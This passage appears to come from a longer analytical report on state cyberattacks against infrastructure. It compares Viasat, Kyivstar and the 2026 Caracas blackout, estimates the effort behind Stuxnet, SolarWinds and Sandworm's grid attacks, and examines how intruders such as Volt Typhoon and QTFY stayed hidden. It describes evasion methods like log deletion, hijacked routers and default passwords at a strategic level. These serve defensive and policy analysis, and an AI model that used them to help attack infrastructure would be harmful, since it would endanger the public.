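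In the Ukrtelecom case, soldiers helped the hackers by capturing the territory where the employee worked. It is harder to find evidence that the Kyivstar hack helped Russia's soldiers. Nobody has linked the outage to a Russian advance that needed it, and Vitiuk said it had little effect on the armed forces, which did not depend on the civilian mobile network. He had an interest in saying so, as the security services did after Viasat. But a week of disruption gave Russia plenty of time to exploit any weakness at the front, and there is no sign that it did. The attack looks more like part of the long effort to wear down Ukrainian society that Maschmeyer describes. By his account, that effort had failed to change Ukraine's foreign policy before 2022.

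### Caracas: what officials have said

American forces flew into Caracas before dawn on 3 January 2026 and captured President Nicolás Maduro. Donald Trump told reporters afterwards that "the lights of Caracas were largely turned off due to a certain expertise". General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command, Space Command and other agencies had been "layering different effects" to open a way in. Many journalists took this to mean that hackers had caused the blackout. Fortune's *America hacked Venezuela's grid to literally turn off the lights* (2026) ruled out bombed towers and severed power lines as the cause.

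Unnamed officials later gave the New York Times a fuller account, which SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout* summarises. They said that cyberattacks had interfered with air defence radars, and that American hackers had cut the power in Caracas and been able to restore it within minutes. Most residents noticed little, but some neighbourhoods near the military base where the Americans seized Maduro had no electricity for up to 36 hours. SC Media's *Cyber strikes during Maduro’s capture substantiated* gives the longest outage as three days, but it cites SecurityWeek for the story, so 36 hours seems more reliable.

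Officials speaking under their own names have been more careful. General Joshua Rudd, who heads Cyber Command, told senators that his staff had integrated "cyber effects and intelligence" with the mission, but *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (Rudd, 2026) does not mention the power grid. In September the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, credited cyber operations with a "flawless intelligence picture", according to *CIA official touts agency’s Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela’s Maduro* (Matishak, 2026). That suggests they helped to find Maduro, which is different from cutting the power.

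### Bullet holes in the substations

Somebody also shot at electrical substations in Caracas. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* reviewed photographs and videos of damage to at least three of them: Panamericana, Escuela Militar and one at Fuerte Tiuna, a military installation. The images show destroyed equipment, leaking oil, blown-in doors and what a former grid engineer identified as .50-calibre bullet holes. Some equipment at Fuerte Tiuna was still burning. The grid and military specialists CyberScoop interviewed agreed that this damage alone could explain the outages.

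Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm in wars, published the locations of the first two substations and the full 4 January statement from Corpoelec, the state power company. Corpoelec reported severe damage at both substations, which had put four high-voltage lines out of service. It had restored power in some districts but listed more than 40 places still without electricity, including Fuerte Tiuna itself. Corpoelec had an obvious interest in describing an attack on civilians, but the pictures support its account of the damage.

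The case for hacking rests partly on how the power failed. Gary Barlet, a former US Air Force cyber officer, said in Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* that the lights went off at once, without the flickering of Venezuela's ordinary blackouts. An unnamed expert added that power failed only where the operation took place. Both observations make a routine breakdown less likely, but a physical attack could also explain them. Automatic protection can disconnect a damaged line almost instantly, and wrecking a substation mainly affects the districts it supplies.

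Barlet's better clue is that several substations had power again within two hours, which he thought was too fast for bombed ones. But crews can sometimes supply a district by another route while a substation is out of action. Corpoelec said on 4 January that it had restored power to Caricuao, a district whose circuit normally draws power from the badly damaged Panamericana substation.

The outages may have had more than one cause. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer whose team was in the country, told CyberScoop that a few areas lost power for some minutes and others for a couple of hours, and that there was no widespread blackout. An attacker who opened breakers remotely and then closed them would be expected to cause short outages. The longer ones, especially those that continued into the next day, fit physical damage. A mix of causes would also explain what the officials told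 the New York Times, though Trump's claim that the lights of Caracas were "largely" off seems exaggerated. IT-Online's *Cyberattack probably took out Caracas power* (2026) quotes the monitoring group NetBlocks, which recorded a loss of internet connections in only parts of the city, matching the power cuts.

### What remains unconfirmed

No government or independent investigator has published technical evidence that a cyberattack cut any power in Caracas, and the short outages could have had other causes. Some military experts suggested graphite bombs, which short-circuit electrical equipment. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber official, pointed out that spies or Venezuelan accomplices could have flipped the switches by hand.

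The order of events is also unknown. Earl Shockley, the former grid engineer, suggested that hackers could have turned off the power first and that gunfire then kept Venezuelan crews from restoring it quickly. Alternatively, the Americans may have attacked the substations because the hack had failed or had not reached far enough. A record of when each breaker opened would help settle this, but an analyst at Dragos doubts that Corpoelec has the necessary data.

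Experts disagree about how hard the hack would have been. Mark Montgomery, the retired rear admiral, calls the Venezuelan grid "an easy cyber target" because it is old, underfunded and badly defended. Daniel thinks old equipment can be harder to break into remotely. Another expert told Axios that the grid runs 50-year-old equipment alongside new controllers, so both could be right about different parts of it. *Layered Ambiguity*, Louise Marie Hurel's analysis for the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that a neglected grid may be easy to disrupt but fails unpredictably, which makes it harder for an attacker to limit the effect.

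The claim about radars is also hard to check. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Wake of Venezuela, Nonkinetic Effects ‘at the Forefront’*, the 150 aircraft in the operation included Growlers, which are built for electronic warfare, and F-35s, which can also help suppress air defences. Hurel notes that nobody outside knows how many of Venezuela's air defences worked before the operation. Hacking, jamming, bombing or poor maintenance could explain any radar screen that went blank that night. Ukrainian investigators likewise could not separate the outage of October 2022 from the effects of that day's missile strikes.

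### The three operations compared

| Measure | Viasat, February 2022 | Kyivstar, December 2023 | Caracas, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Tens of thousands of customers, most of them outside Ukraine | Millions of mobile customers | Parts of one city |
| Preparation time | More than a year, on Maschmeyer's estimate | Months inside the network | Months, on Montgomery's estimate |
| Physical effect | Satellite internet lost, for some customers for weeks; modems repairable | Mobile service disrupted for about a week | Power lost for between minutes and 36 hours; hackers' share unknown |
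| Strategic payoff | No measurable gain on the battlefield | None known | Maduro captured; hackers' share unknown |

The Caracas operation caused the least disruption but accompanied the greatest success, while the Kyivstar attack cut off the most people and brought no visible gain. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the value of a cyberattack depended mainly on how much it disrupted. But three cases with so much uncertainty can't establish a rule, and the success in Caracas may have owed almost nothing to the blackout.

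### What hacking added to force

Hurel thinks people often overstate the case for hacking once a military operation is under way, because bombing a target is more certain to work. The damage in Caracas supports her view, since soldiers with heavy machine guns could put a substation out of action without months of preparation, and the power stayed off. She also argues that the raid depended on disabling the air defences, which jamming or bombs could have done whether or not the city had power.

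Hacking could still do some things that force could not. The Viasat hackers disabled modems in homes and offices across Ukraine within about an hour, and no air force could have found and bombed them all. Russia could have tried to jam the satellite's signals or destroy the satellite, but destroying it would have been an open attack on an American company's property. Hacking was less conspicuous, and Russia could plausibly deny it, at least for a while.

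If the officials are right that hackers could turn the power back on within minutes, the cyberattack in Caracas had an advantage over bombing because it could be reversed. A bombed transformer stays broken, and hospital patients may depend on it. During Venezuela's 2019 blackout, which most experts attribute to a fire on transmission lines, 26 people reportedly died as hospitals struggled to keep equipment running. An attacker who wants the country's new leaders to cooperate afterwards has a reason to avoid a repeat. But the Americans seem to have given up this advantage near the base, where they presumably wanted the power to stay off.

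Information may have been the most useful contribution to the raid, more so than a few minutes of darkness. Shockley explains that watching a grid's control system for long enough reveals where the power flows and which failures would hurt most, which helps planners choose what to shoot at. Ellis's account of how the CIA located Maduro also suggests that information was important. Nextgov/FCW (2026) reports that the NSA oversaw support for geolocation during the operation. Gathering this kind of intelligence is ordinary espionage and has no physical effect of its own.

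### Why a few minutes can be enough

How useful an outage is depends on what the attacker can do before it ends. Suppose that a garrison normally sees approaching helicopters on its radar 12 minutes before they land and needs ten minutes to man its guns, which leaves two minutes to spare. If a power cut disables the radar for the first eight of those 12 minutes, the garrison has only four minutes' warning, and its guns are ready six minutes after the landing. Ellis said that American troops caught Maduro within four minutes of reaching the ground. A raid that quick would capture its target at least two minutes before the guns were ready.

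All of these times except Ellis's are invented. A radar with its own generator would also spoil the plan. But the same eight-minute blackout on an ordinary night would do little more than stop some lifts. The six-hour blackout in western Ukraine in 2015 lasted 45 times as long, but Russia had no troops waiting to exploit it.

Russia's attack on Viasat was well timed, coming as Russian troops crossed the border, but that was not enough because the Ukrainians had other ways to communicate. A brief disruption helps the attacker only if the defenders have no substitute while it lasts. *Cyber Effects in Warfare* argues that militaries will find fewer workarounds as they rely more on information technology. That may be right, but an army that expects such attacks can also buy a backup system.

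American operations against Venezuela during Trump's first term show how little hacking may achieve without force. *The Cyber Regime Change Pipe Dream* (Uren, 2025) summarises CNN's reporting that the CIA disabled the computer network of Maduro's intelligence service, and that Cyber Command interrupted the satellite communications of Russian mercenaries sent to protect him. CNN's sources said both operations worked, but Maduro stayed in power. The 2026 operation removed him in a night. The obvious difference is that the United States sent soldiers to get him, but it had also built up its forces for months and probably knew far more about where he was.

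Hackers supporting a military operation may need a year to prepare an attack that is useful only on one particular morning, and they can lose their access the day before. If they strike too early, they warn the defenders. Montgomery says that in Caracas, it took months to find cyber targets, days to plan the physical strikes and one night to carry out both. Hurel suggests that planners might keep a cyberattack as a backup in case their preferred weapons fail. Planners also have to consider that an attack may reveal access that would be more valuable for watching the country afterwards.

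## People, time and money behind the operations

Montgomery's timetable for Caracas includes months spent looking for cyber targets, but it leaves out staff and money, as do most public accounts of state hacking. Investigators can date an intrusion from log files, domain registrations and the dates inside malicious code, but they can rarely tell from these traces how many people did the work or what it cost.

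| Operation | Preparation time | People | Cost to the attacker | How firm the figures are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | About 2 years before it entered Natanz, 4 before the known losses | 5 to 10 core developers, plus an unknown number of others | $20 million or $1 billion, depending on the source | Dates fairly firm; people and cost rough |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | 19 months | Unknown | Unknown | Fairly firm; the count starts with a dated email |
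| Kyiv, December 2016 | 12 months after the previous attack, or 31 in all | Unknown | Unknown | Fairly firm, but overlaps with the row above |
| WannaCry | At least 3 months | Unknown | Unknown | Weak; rests on one early version |
| NotPetya | About 6 months | Unknown | Unknown | Fair; the starting point is a judgement |
| SolarWinds | At least 16 months | 1,000 or more engineers, according to Microsoft | Unknown | Time firm as a minimum; headcount weak |
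| Viasat | More than a year | Unknown | Unknown | Weak; one researcher's estimate |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | About 4 months inside the network | Unknown | Unknown | Firm as a minimum |
| Poland, December 2025 | 11 days from the first scan to the stopped turbine | Unknown | Unknown | Firm, but leaves out the earlier break-in |
| Caracas | Months | Unknown | Unknown | Weak; one outsider's estimate |

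Volt Typhoon has no row because nobody knows of an attack to count up to.

Even the better figures depend on when the count starts and ends. Maschmeyer, citing Symantec, gives Stuxnet five years of development. But somebody registered its control domains in November 2005 and the code was in Iran by the autumn of 2007, so the five years seem to run to its discovery in 2010 and include a long stretch of the attack itself. His 31 months for the Kyiv blackout begin in May 2014, when Sandworm sent the emails that led to the earlier blackout of 2015. Adding the figures for the two Ukrainian blackouts therefore counts the first 19 months twice.

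### What Stuxnet cost

Symantec's dossier on Stuxnet estimated, from the finished code alone, that the work might have taken five to ten core developers about six months, not counting testers, managers and others. That is 2.5 to 5 person-years. At an invented but plausible rate of $200,000 a year per developer, writing the code would have cost between $500,000 and $1 million.

Other estimates are far higher. In 2024 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant put the cost of developing Stuxnet at about a billion dollars. The malware researchers Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen doubted this, according to a SecurityWeek article quoted in a reader's comment on Graham Cluley's blog post *Stuxnet*. Raiu's own estimate was $20 million. At $200,000 per person per year, $20 million pays for 100 person-years and a billion dollars pays for 5,000, or 1,000 people for five years.

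A billion dollars is hard to believe for the software alone. It is more plausible for the whole campaign, including the years of spying, the agents and the test plant, but it is only a guess that the figure covers all of that. The $20 million figure is easier to reconcile with Symantec's estimate, since it would pay for about 20 times as much work as the core programming.

*Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) compares what Stuxnet cost the attackers with what it cost Iran. Slayton subtracts the cost of attacking from its benefit, does the same for defending, and compares the results. Her summary ranks the costs but gives no dollar totals. She concludes that the United States and Israel probably spent far more than Iran, and that they set back its nuclear programme by less than three months. Skilled labour made up most of the cost on both sides. The attackers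 paid for people who could find zero-days and for nuclear engineers who understood enrichment, but they spent the most on intelligence.

A reviewer for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, thought the comparison of costs mattered less than what a successful attack achieves. The operation was enormous, and Iran's security measures were rather cheap because Natanz was isolated, so the result may not hold elsewhere. A plant without an internet connection is cheap to protect and expensive to reach, while the Polish heating plant had a controller that still used its factory password. Slayton similarly argues that one can assess the balance between attack and defence only for particular operations and adversaries. She also thinks both governments valued the fate of Iran's programme at far more than they spent, so the high price was no reason for the attackers to hold back.

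### A thousand engineers for SolarWinds

In February 2021 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that more than 1,000 engineers had probably worked on the SolarWinds attack. If 1,000 people had worked full time for the 16 months of preparation, the total would be 1,333 person-years, more than 260 times Symantec's upper estimate for Stuxnet's core developers. If each had worked for two weeks, the total would be under 40 person-years.

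Smith gave no breakdown by task or length of time, so the headcount can't show how much work the attack took. Caution is also warranted because the SVR had broken into Microsoft, and a breach looks less avoidable if there were many attackers. The figure would mean more than nine engineers for each of the 109 organisations that the SVR exploited. That is possible, since most of them could have been writing tools or running servers, but it makes a staff shortage a less likely reason for the small number of victims. Microsoft may also have overestimated the headcount if it based it on the variety of tools, since software can generate such variations.

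Symantec tried to count the core programmers behind Stuxnet, while Smith apparently counted everyone who contributed to the SolarWinds operation. Their estimates are therefore not good evidence that SolarWinds took a hundred times as many people as Stuxnet.

### Smeets's five inputs

In *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Smeets says a military hacking force needs people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation.

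He puts people first. A cyber force needs developers and operators, but also lawyers, strategists and specialists who select targets. Headcount is a poor measure of its strength, because 50 hackers may be able to do a great deal or almost nothing, whereas the strength of an air force with 50 modern fighters is roughly known. Hackers also lose skills they don't use. Some governments thought they could train an operator in six weeks, while others have concluded that it takes at least a year.

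He thinks exploits may matter least. Most military operations use flaws that the software's maker already knows about, and an attacker who understands a network well can often get in without a zero-day. He makes an exception for worms, and agrees that WannaCry and NotPetya would probably have done much less damage without the leaked EternalBlue exploit.

Tools are the programs that intruders use once inside a network. They range from Stuxnet's payloads to the simple wipers that Russia used in Ukraine in 2022, which Smeets describes as almost disposable. Infrastructure includes the servers that control an operation and the ranges, or model networks, on which operators practise. Smeets says European governments have built ranges for a few million dollars, while the US Army is investing a billion. A cheap range can copy only a small part of a real network.

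Organisation covers who is allowed to do what, and when. Several European cyber commands are allowed to operate only in wartime, so they struggle to keep good staff or give them experience. Sandworm's operators, by contrast, have spent years practising on real Ukrainian networks.

These costs continue after an attack is ready. Smeets argues in a 2018 article that an attack on a vital civilian system, such as a power grid, probably costs more than an attack on one military system. But a state that wants to respond to an enemy's moves by attacking military systems needs a separate capability for each place where fighting might start, and must keep them all working as the targets change. With five possible fronts, it may have to maintain five sets of access and use only one. Volt Typhoon's operators do the same kind of maintenance when they return to old victims for new passwords.

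### Work that a keyboard cannot do

Much of this work is thinking and typing, which software can in principle do. The rest depends on a person in a particular place, a piece of equipment or an official's consent.

| Input | Mostly thinking and typing | Needs something else |
|---|---|---|
| People | Reading manuals, exploring networks, sorting stolen files | Recruiting an insider; learning what a plant's engineers never wrote down |
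| Exploits | Finding flaws and writing code to use them | Obtaining a rare device in order to study it |
| Tools | Writing malware and trying it on ordinary computers | Testing it on real controllers and machinery |
| Infrastructure | Setting up and hiding servers | Building a practice range with industrial equipment |
| Organisation | Drafting plans and legal opinions | Getting approval; coordinating with troops |

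Operations vary greatly in how much of the work can be done remotely. Someone at a desk in Moscow could have done nearly everything SolarWinds required. Kyivstar needed an insider, if the SBU is right, and Stuxnet needed a person to carry the code into Iran.

In *The Economics of Cyberwar*, Bellovin finds Stuxnet's precise targeting striking because it showed how much its makers knew about the target's network. Intruders can steal some of this knowledge as files. But Slayton argues that engineers pass on much of what it takes to run a plant by word of mouth, so an attacker has to send spies, which is expensive and risky. Her example is how Iran's engineers set and controlled the pressure in the centrifuges.

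Langner worked out the shape of a cascade more easily than he had expected, from control-room screens shown on Iranian television and in photographs of Ahmadinejad's 2008 visit to Natanz. The first version of Stuxnet had already reached Iran by then, so the attackers must have learned the layout another way. Langner thinks their source knew the plant extremely well.

Few people are needed to approve an operation, but they can stop it. Smeets told Hear This Idea that until 2018 an American operation like Stuxnet needed the president's consent, and that Barack Obama, who inherited the programme, worried about its legality. A finished plan may also go unused, as did Nitro Zeus, an American plan for wider attacks on Iran's infrastructure.

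### The test centrifuges

The United States and Israel tested Stuxnet on a replica of part of the plant at Natanz. Smeets says they used centrifuges from Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya. Libya had bought its equipment from A. Q. Khan's network, and its centrifuges were based on the same stolen design as Iran's IR-1 centrifuge, which made them close substitutes.

Langner infers from the code that Stuxnet's developers had a complete test cascade, which would have had 164 centrifuges with their valves, sensors and controllers. Smeets gives no number, and his account of Stuxnet draws on journalists whose sources were mostly anonymous. Both accounts support the existence of a test plant, but its size is Langner's inference.

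The developers needed physical tests to find out how fast the pressure rose after the valves closed, whether the sensors gave enough warning to stop in time, and how much stress a rotor could take before it broke. A simulation could have helped only if they already knew how a poorly made IR-1 centrifuge behaves outside its normal operating limits.

Physical tests also take longer than software tests. A programmer can correct a mistake and rerun the program within seconds, but when a rotor breaks, somebody has to clear away the wreckage, install another centrifuge and bring it up to speed. Testing for gradual wear takes even longer. Stuxnet's speed attack struck about every 27 days, so a realistic test of six strikes would have lasted about four and a half months unless the testers shortened the waits.

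Langner, quoted in Schneier's *More on Stuxnet* (2013), estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack. He says most of that money went into the valve attack, because disguising it required a working cascade. He had no access to the attackers' financial records, so the share is an expert's guess. But he is surely right that making damage look like ordinary breakdowns takes more testing than causing it.

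### Did later attacks on the grid take less work?

Sandworm took longer to prepare its second blackout than its first, counting from May 2014, but less time counting only the new work. The first blackout better shows how much time a beginner needs. According to Maschmeyer, the hackers took about five months to get from the first emails to the industrial control systems, then 14 more months to learn how to operate the equipment, nearly three quarters of the total.

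Sandworm then spent 12 months building Industroyer, which could in theory have caused outages of a few days at several sites, but the power was back after 75 minutes. The tool meant to disable the protective relays failed because of a simple mistake. Maschmeyer explains that the equipment's protocol reversed the order of network addresses, which Sandworm had not allowed for, so the commands made no sense. A test on one real relay would probably have exposed the error.

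By October 2022 Sandworm could skip most of the work that had gone into Industroyer, because it used the victim's own MicroSCADA program. In Poland the attackers reused their access to a wind farm to reach the heating plant, and relied on default passwords for much of the rest of the operation.

These shortcuts limited what the attackers could do. MicroSCADA let Sandworm open breakers as an operator would, but that method works only at sites that use the program, and it gave Sandworm no known way to damage equipment. In Poland the attackers could stop a turbine, but the staff soon restarted it. Longer preparation did not always produce a stronger attack, though. The 2015 blackout took 19 months of work and interrupted only about 0.015 per cent of Ukraine's daily electricity consumption. The 2016 attack took an extra year and used a more dangerous tool, but the tool didn't work.

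Haste more clearly hurt a 2014 operation against Ukraine's election commission. Ukraine announced a presidential election that March, and hackers disrupted the commission's computers on 21 May, four days before the vote. They had only two or three months to prepare and overlooked the commission's backups, so staff restored the system in time for the election.

### Could others do it without a state's resources?

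Langner thinks Stuxnet's cost is a poor guide to what later attackers would have to spend. He accepts that criminals and terrorists could not have managed the intelligence gathering, infiltration and testing it required, but he attributes those demands to the attackers' choice of target and their wish to stay hidden. Few other attackers would need to make an attack on a secret enrichment plant look like bad engineering.

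Ordinary power stations and chemical plants are easier to study because they use similar control systems from a few manufacturers. An engineer who knows the system at one plant can apply most of that knowledge at another. Langner suggests that attackers could recruit such engineers, who often work unpleasant shifts for modest pay, instead of teaching hackers how a plant works. Attackers could also start from the plant's safety studies, which describe how its equipment might fail. Once an expert has designed an attack, programmers can package it so less skilled people can use it.

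He also argues that attackers should put their effort into hitting many targets, because disabling one substation achieves little, while disabling many at once could set off cascading failures across the grid. The Polish attack only partly tests this, because the more than 30 sites the attackers reached were wind and solar farms that the grid could have done without.

Langner is right about attackers who will accept any victim at any time, because they can manage with very little. Smeets drew a comparison with theft when he spoke to Hear This Idea. Anyone with a hammer can take a handbag from a parked car on a dark street, he said, but taking a particular handbag from a particular moving car at two in the afternoon requires planning, surveillance and probably a team. The former employee in Kansas shut down a water treatment process with an old password and no help from a government.

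However, the known attacks that cut off electricity to large numbers of people all came from groups linked to states. This doesn't prove that others couldn't do it, and Langner admits he can't explain why nobody had tried, but it leaves his claim about many simultaneous targets untested. If a group wanted to black out 50 substations and needed two weeks of an engineer's time to adapt its code to each, ten engineers could finish the work in ten weeks, so labour alone would not rule out a small group. But the group would also have to break into all 50 substations, keep that access until the last one was ready, and find equipment to test the code on.

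## How long intruders stayed hidden and how they were found

A group that wants to strike 50 substations on the same day has to stay hidden in each one until it has prepared all 50. In the known state operations, intruders went unnoticed for months or years, though the published figures don't all measure the same thing.

| Operation | Time hidden | Who found it | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
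| Stuxnet | Nearly three years, from autumn 2007 to 2010 | People outside Natanz | Crashing computers |
| fast16 | Unknown in the victims' networks; more than 20 years until the first public analysis | A researcher at SentinelOne | An old file whose name matched a leaked NSA list |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | At least 6 months, or up to 19 counting from the first emails | The electricity distributors | The blackout |
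| SolarWinds | About 23 months at SolarWinds, about 7 in the chosen victims' networks | FireEye | An unfamiliar device registered to an employee |
| Kyivstar | Months | Kyivstar | The destruction of its network |
| Volt Typhoon | At least 5 years in some networks, about 300 days at one utility in Littleton, Massachusetts | US agencies; the FBI in Littleton's case | Unclear for Littleton |
| QTFY, a Chinese group | Unknown in any one network; the group was active for 8 years | The FBI | An incident at NASA in 2019 |

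Only some of these figures are dwell times. QTFY's eight years are the group's whole period of activity, and nobody knows how long fast16 ran on a victim's computers.

### Crashing computers in Iran

According to Zero Day, Stuxnet went undetected for three years, until it spread to computers outside Natanz and made them crash. The crashes in 2010 were an accident, since the code was supposed to do nothing on ordinary computers. Broken centrifuges hadn't exposed it earlier because Iran's IR-1 centrifuges often broke anyway.

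After the attackers turned Stuxnet into a worm, it spread to thousands of computers they knew nothing about. They couldn't test the code on all of them, and a fault on any one could prompt someone to investigate. The worm's wide spread probably exposed it, and the attackers might have kept it secret longer if they had still had a person to carry the code into the target site.

### An unfamiliar device at FireEye

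From late March 2020, the SVR's backdoor reached the networks of thousands of SolarWinds customers, including federal agencies with their own security staff. Nobody exposed it for more than eight months, until FireEye, a company that investigates break-ins for others, found the intruders in its own network. By the usual account, FireEye noticed an unfamiliar device registered to one of its employees. Many companies ask staff to confirm a login on their phone, so intruders who register their own phone to an employee's account can pass this check.

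The attackers had carefully disguised their malware, but someone discovered them by looking at an employee's list of devices and asking about one of them. They had chosen to break into FireEye, a company whose staff look for intruders for a living. We can't know how much longer the operation would have lasted if they had left FireEye alone, but none of the other victims had exposed it by then.

### A phone call to Littleton

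The Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments supply two small towns northwest of Boston. On a Friday afternoon in November 2023, the week before Thanksgiving, the general manager, Nick Lawler, got a call from a man who said he was from the FBI. As the American Public Power Association tells it, the caller said that Volt Typhoon had broken into about 200 infrastructure organisations, including Littleton's utility, and asked Lawler to click on a link in his personal email. Lawler thought it was a scam. He wrote down the agent's name and called the local field office himself, but he still wasn't convinced until federal agents arrived on Monday morning. (The Record has the assistant general manager, David Ketchen, taking the call.)

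The intruders had been in the network since February, according to WaterISAC's *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon's Breach* (2025). The usual figure of 300 days comes from reports such as SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days*. The phone call came between 262 and 289 days after they got in, depending on the day in February, so the figure is either rounded up or includes the time it took to remove them. Lawler told Boston 25 News, in *Targeting American Utilities*, that the intruders had used a zero-day in the utility's firewall.

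The utility had already begun installing monitoring equipment for its industrial network, and it sped up the work because of the FBI's warning. Dragos (2025), which supplied the equipment, says it confirmed that the intruders were moving between machines through Windows file sharing and remote desktop sessions, close to the systems that control physical equipment. Staff removed them and redesigned the network, which had carried office and industrial traffic together. The investigation found no theft of sensitive customer data. Dragos is describing its own product, but it credits the equipment only with tracing the intruders after the FBI's warning, not with discovering them.

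It is unclear how the FBI compiled its list of 200 victims. It may have done so by watching the KV botnet, Volt Typhoon's network of hijacked routers, which it disrupted a month later. An outside party can see things that no single victim can. If an intruder logs in to a utility through a hijacked home router, the utility sees what looks like one employee working from home, but a telecoms company that carries the router's traffic may see it connecting to a dozen utilities in a week. Lumen (2026) says it uses a similar method, looking for attackers' machines working together across the internet's main lines instead of waiting for signs of infection on a victim's equipment.

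### fast16 in the archive

In October 2017 somebody uploaded a file to VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files with many antivirus programs at once. The file was part of fast16, the malware that falsified simulations of nuclear explosions, and was already twelve years old. Zetter suggests the uploader may have belonged to the Shadow Brokers, the group that had leaked the NSA's tools that year, but nobody knows who it was. Nobody took an interest in the file for two years.

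Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne had seen the name "fast16" in the leaked list of drivers. He and his colleagues were trying to find out when makers of advanced malware began building Lua, a small programming language, into their tools. Compiled Lua code begins with a recognisable sequence of bytes, SentinelOne explains, so the researchers searched old malware collections for it. In 2019 they found an ordinary-looking Windows service program. Its developers had left in it a file path from their own computer that ended in "fast16".

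That connected the file to the NSA's list but didn't explain its purpose. Guerrero-Saade spent years trying to decipher it, and Zetter reports that he and another researcher, Vitaly Kamluk, finally got an answer with the help of AI. As one step, SentinelOne used the malware's rules for finding its target to search a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more of the rules, and those were programs for precise engineering and physics calculations. The researchers still had three candidates. In May 2026, Symantec confirmed one of them and added another.

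Besides avoiding certain security products, fast16 kept to the local network, and Symantec found that it gave its files the dates of genuine Windows files. Stuxnet's makers let their program spread beyond the local network, and it was discovered within about a year. Nobody is known to have reported fast16 from a victim's computer. Almost a decade after the upload, only one antivirus program on VirusTotal flagged the main file, and with little confidence.

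### QTFY was known long before it was stopped

On 26 August 2026 the US government seized three internet domains belonging to QTFY, a hacking group employed by a private company in Nanjing. The Justice Department's announcement, *Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms* (2026), lists NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Senate and the department itself among the victims, although CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* says the attempt on the Senate failed. The NSA (2026) says the group was founded in 2018.

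The eight years overstate how long the group stayed hidden, because the FBI had been investigating since at least 2019. The investigation began after hackers tried to exploit a flaw in a VPN product at NASA. Investigators traced the internet addresses to locations and email accounts in China, according to The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools*. The group had rented servers from ordinary companies, one of which had sent abuse complaints to those accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Justice Department seizes domains it says Chinese state-sponsored hackers used*. The group later bought its three domains through PayPal, and all of them contained its initials.

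None of this stopped QTFY from using several zero-days to enter three Department of Energy national laboratories in September 2024, after five years of FBI investigation. Its scanning platform, QScan, carried out more than two million scanning and attack tasks on a single day that year. A second platform, QTRouter, sent the group's traffic through hijacked household devices to hide its origin. One of Lumen's researchers told The Hacker News (2026) that they had been tracking QTRouter for more than 18 months by the time of the seizures.

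QTFY's case shows that how long an intruder stays unknown can differ from how long it can keep working, a distinction that a single dwell time hides. Investigators may know a group well without knowing which networks it is in, or they may keep quiet to learn more. A defender who hears nothing from the authorities therefore can't conclude that nobody has found anything.

### Fourteen days for an ordinary intrusion

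*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median dwell time of 14 days for intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. Littleton's intruders stayed more than twice that long, and the SVR was inside SolarWinds for nearly six times that long.

The victims in the seven cases above rarely found the intruders through their own routine checks, though FireEye, a security company, did. In Ukraine and at Kyivstar, the effects of the attack revealed the intrusion, while Littleton learned of it from a phone call. Ordinary victims find intruders themselves more often. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), they did so in 52 per cent of cases, heard from an outside party in 34 per cent and heard from the attackers in 14 per cent.

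That last share helps explain the short median dwell time. Ransomware gangs have to tell their victims about the attack to get paid, and they usually do so as soon as they can. In 44 per cent of ransomware cases, the attackers were the first to reveal the intrusion. Spies and saboteurs waiting for a war have no such reason to reveal themselves.

State groups also hide on routers, firewalls and VPN appliances. Unlike office computers and servers, these mostly don't run security software, and they have little storage and leave investigators few traces. In cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that intruders put on such equipment, the average dwell time was 393 days. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so when they find a backdoor that old, the records of its first ten months are gone. Intruders who delete logs and live off the land are even harder to find.

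Patches often come too late to keep such groups out. Kutscher estimates that attackers started exploiting a flaw, on average, seven days before the vendor released a fix.

### The intrusions nobody has found

All of these figures come from intrusions that somebody found. This makes typical dwell times look shorter than they are, even if every intruder is equally good at hiding. Suppose 100 intrusions begin on the same day and defenders have a 2 per cent chance each month of finding any one that is still hidden. After two years they have found about 38, with an average dwell time of just under a year. The other 62 are missing from the record because they last longer. If one waited long enough to find all 100, the average would be 50 months.

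Differences in skill among real intruders make the problem worse, because the best are the least likely to appear in the record at all. SentinelOne warns that other important tools may still be sitting unrecognised in malware collections. Robert Lee of Dragos told The Record that several of the largest American electricity companies can find and remove Volt Typhoon, but he doesn't expect water utilities to be able to. The known cases therefore come disproportionately from organisations that can look for intruders, or that somebody else was watching. Missing logs also make intrusions look shorter than they were, because investigators can date an intrusion only from the earliest surviving trace.

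The table is also biased the other way, towards long operations. Its seven operations are famous partly because they lasted so long or did so much, so they are no guide to the average attempt. A state operation that defenders catch on its second day may never make the news, and the defenders may not even learn that a state was behind it. Mandiant's median of 122 days for espionage is a better guide, though it covers only organisations that called in Mandiant. It also leaves out intrusions that are still hidden, so it is probably too low for espionage intrusions in general, by an unknown amount.

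### What discovery costs the attacker

An intruder who only watches can stay for years, but one who cuts the power or erases servers usually loses access by doing so. The victim notices, disconnects machines, changes passwords and calls in investigators, who then tell other companies what to look for. After the 2015 blackout, Sandworm needed another year to prepare the next one.

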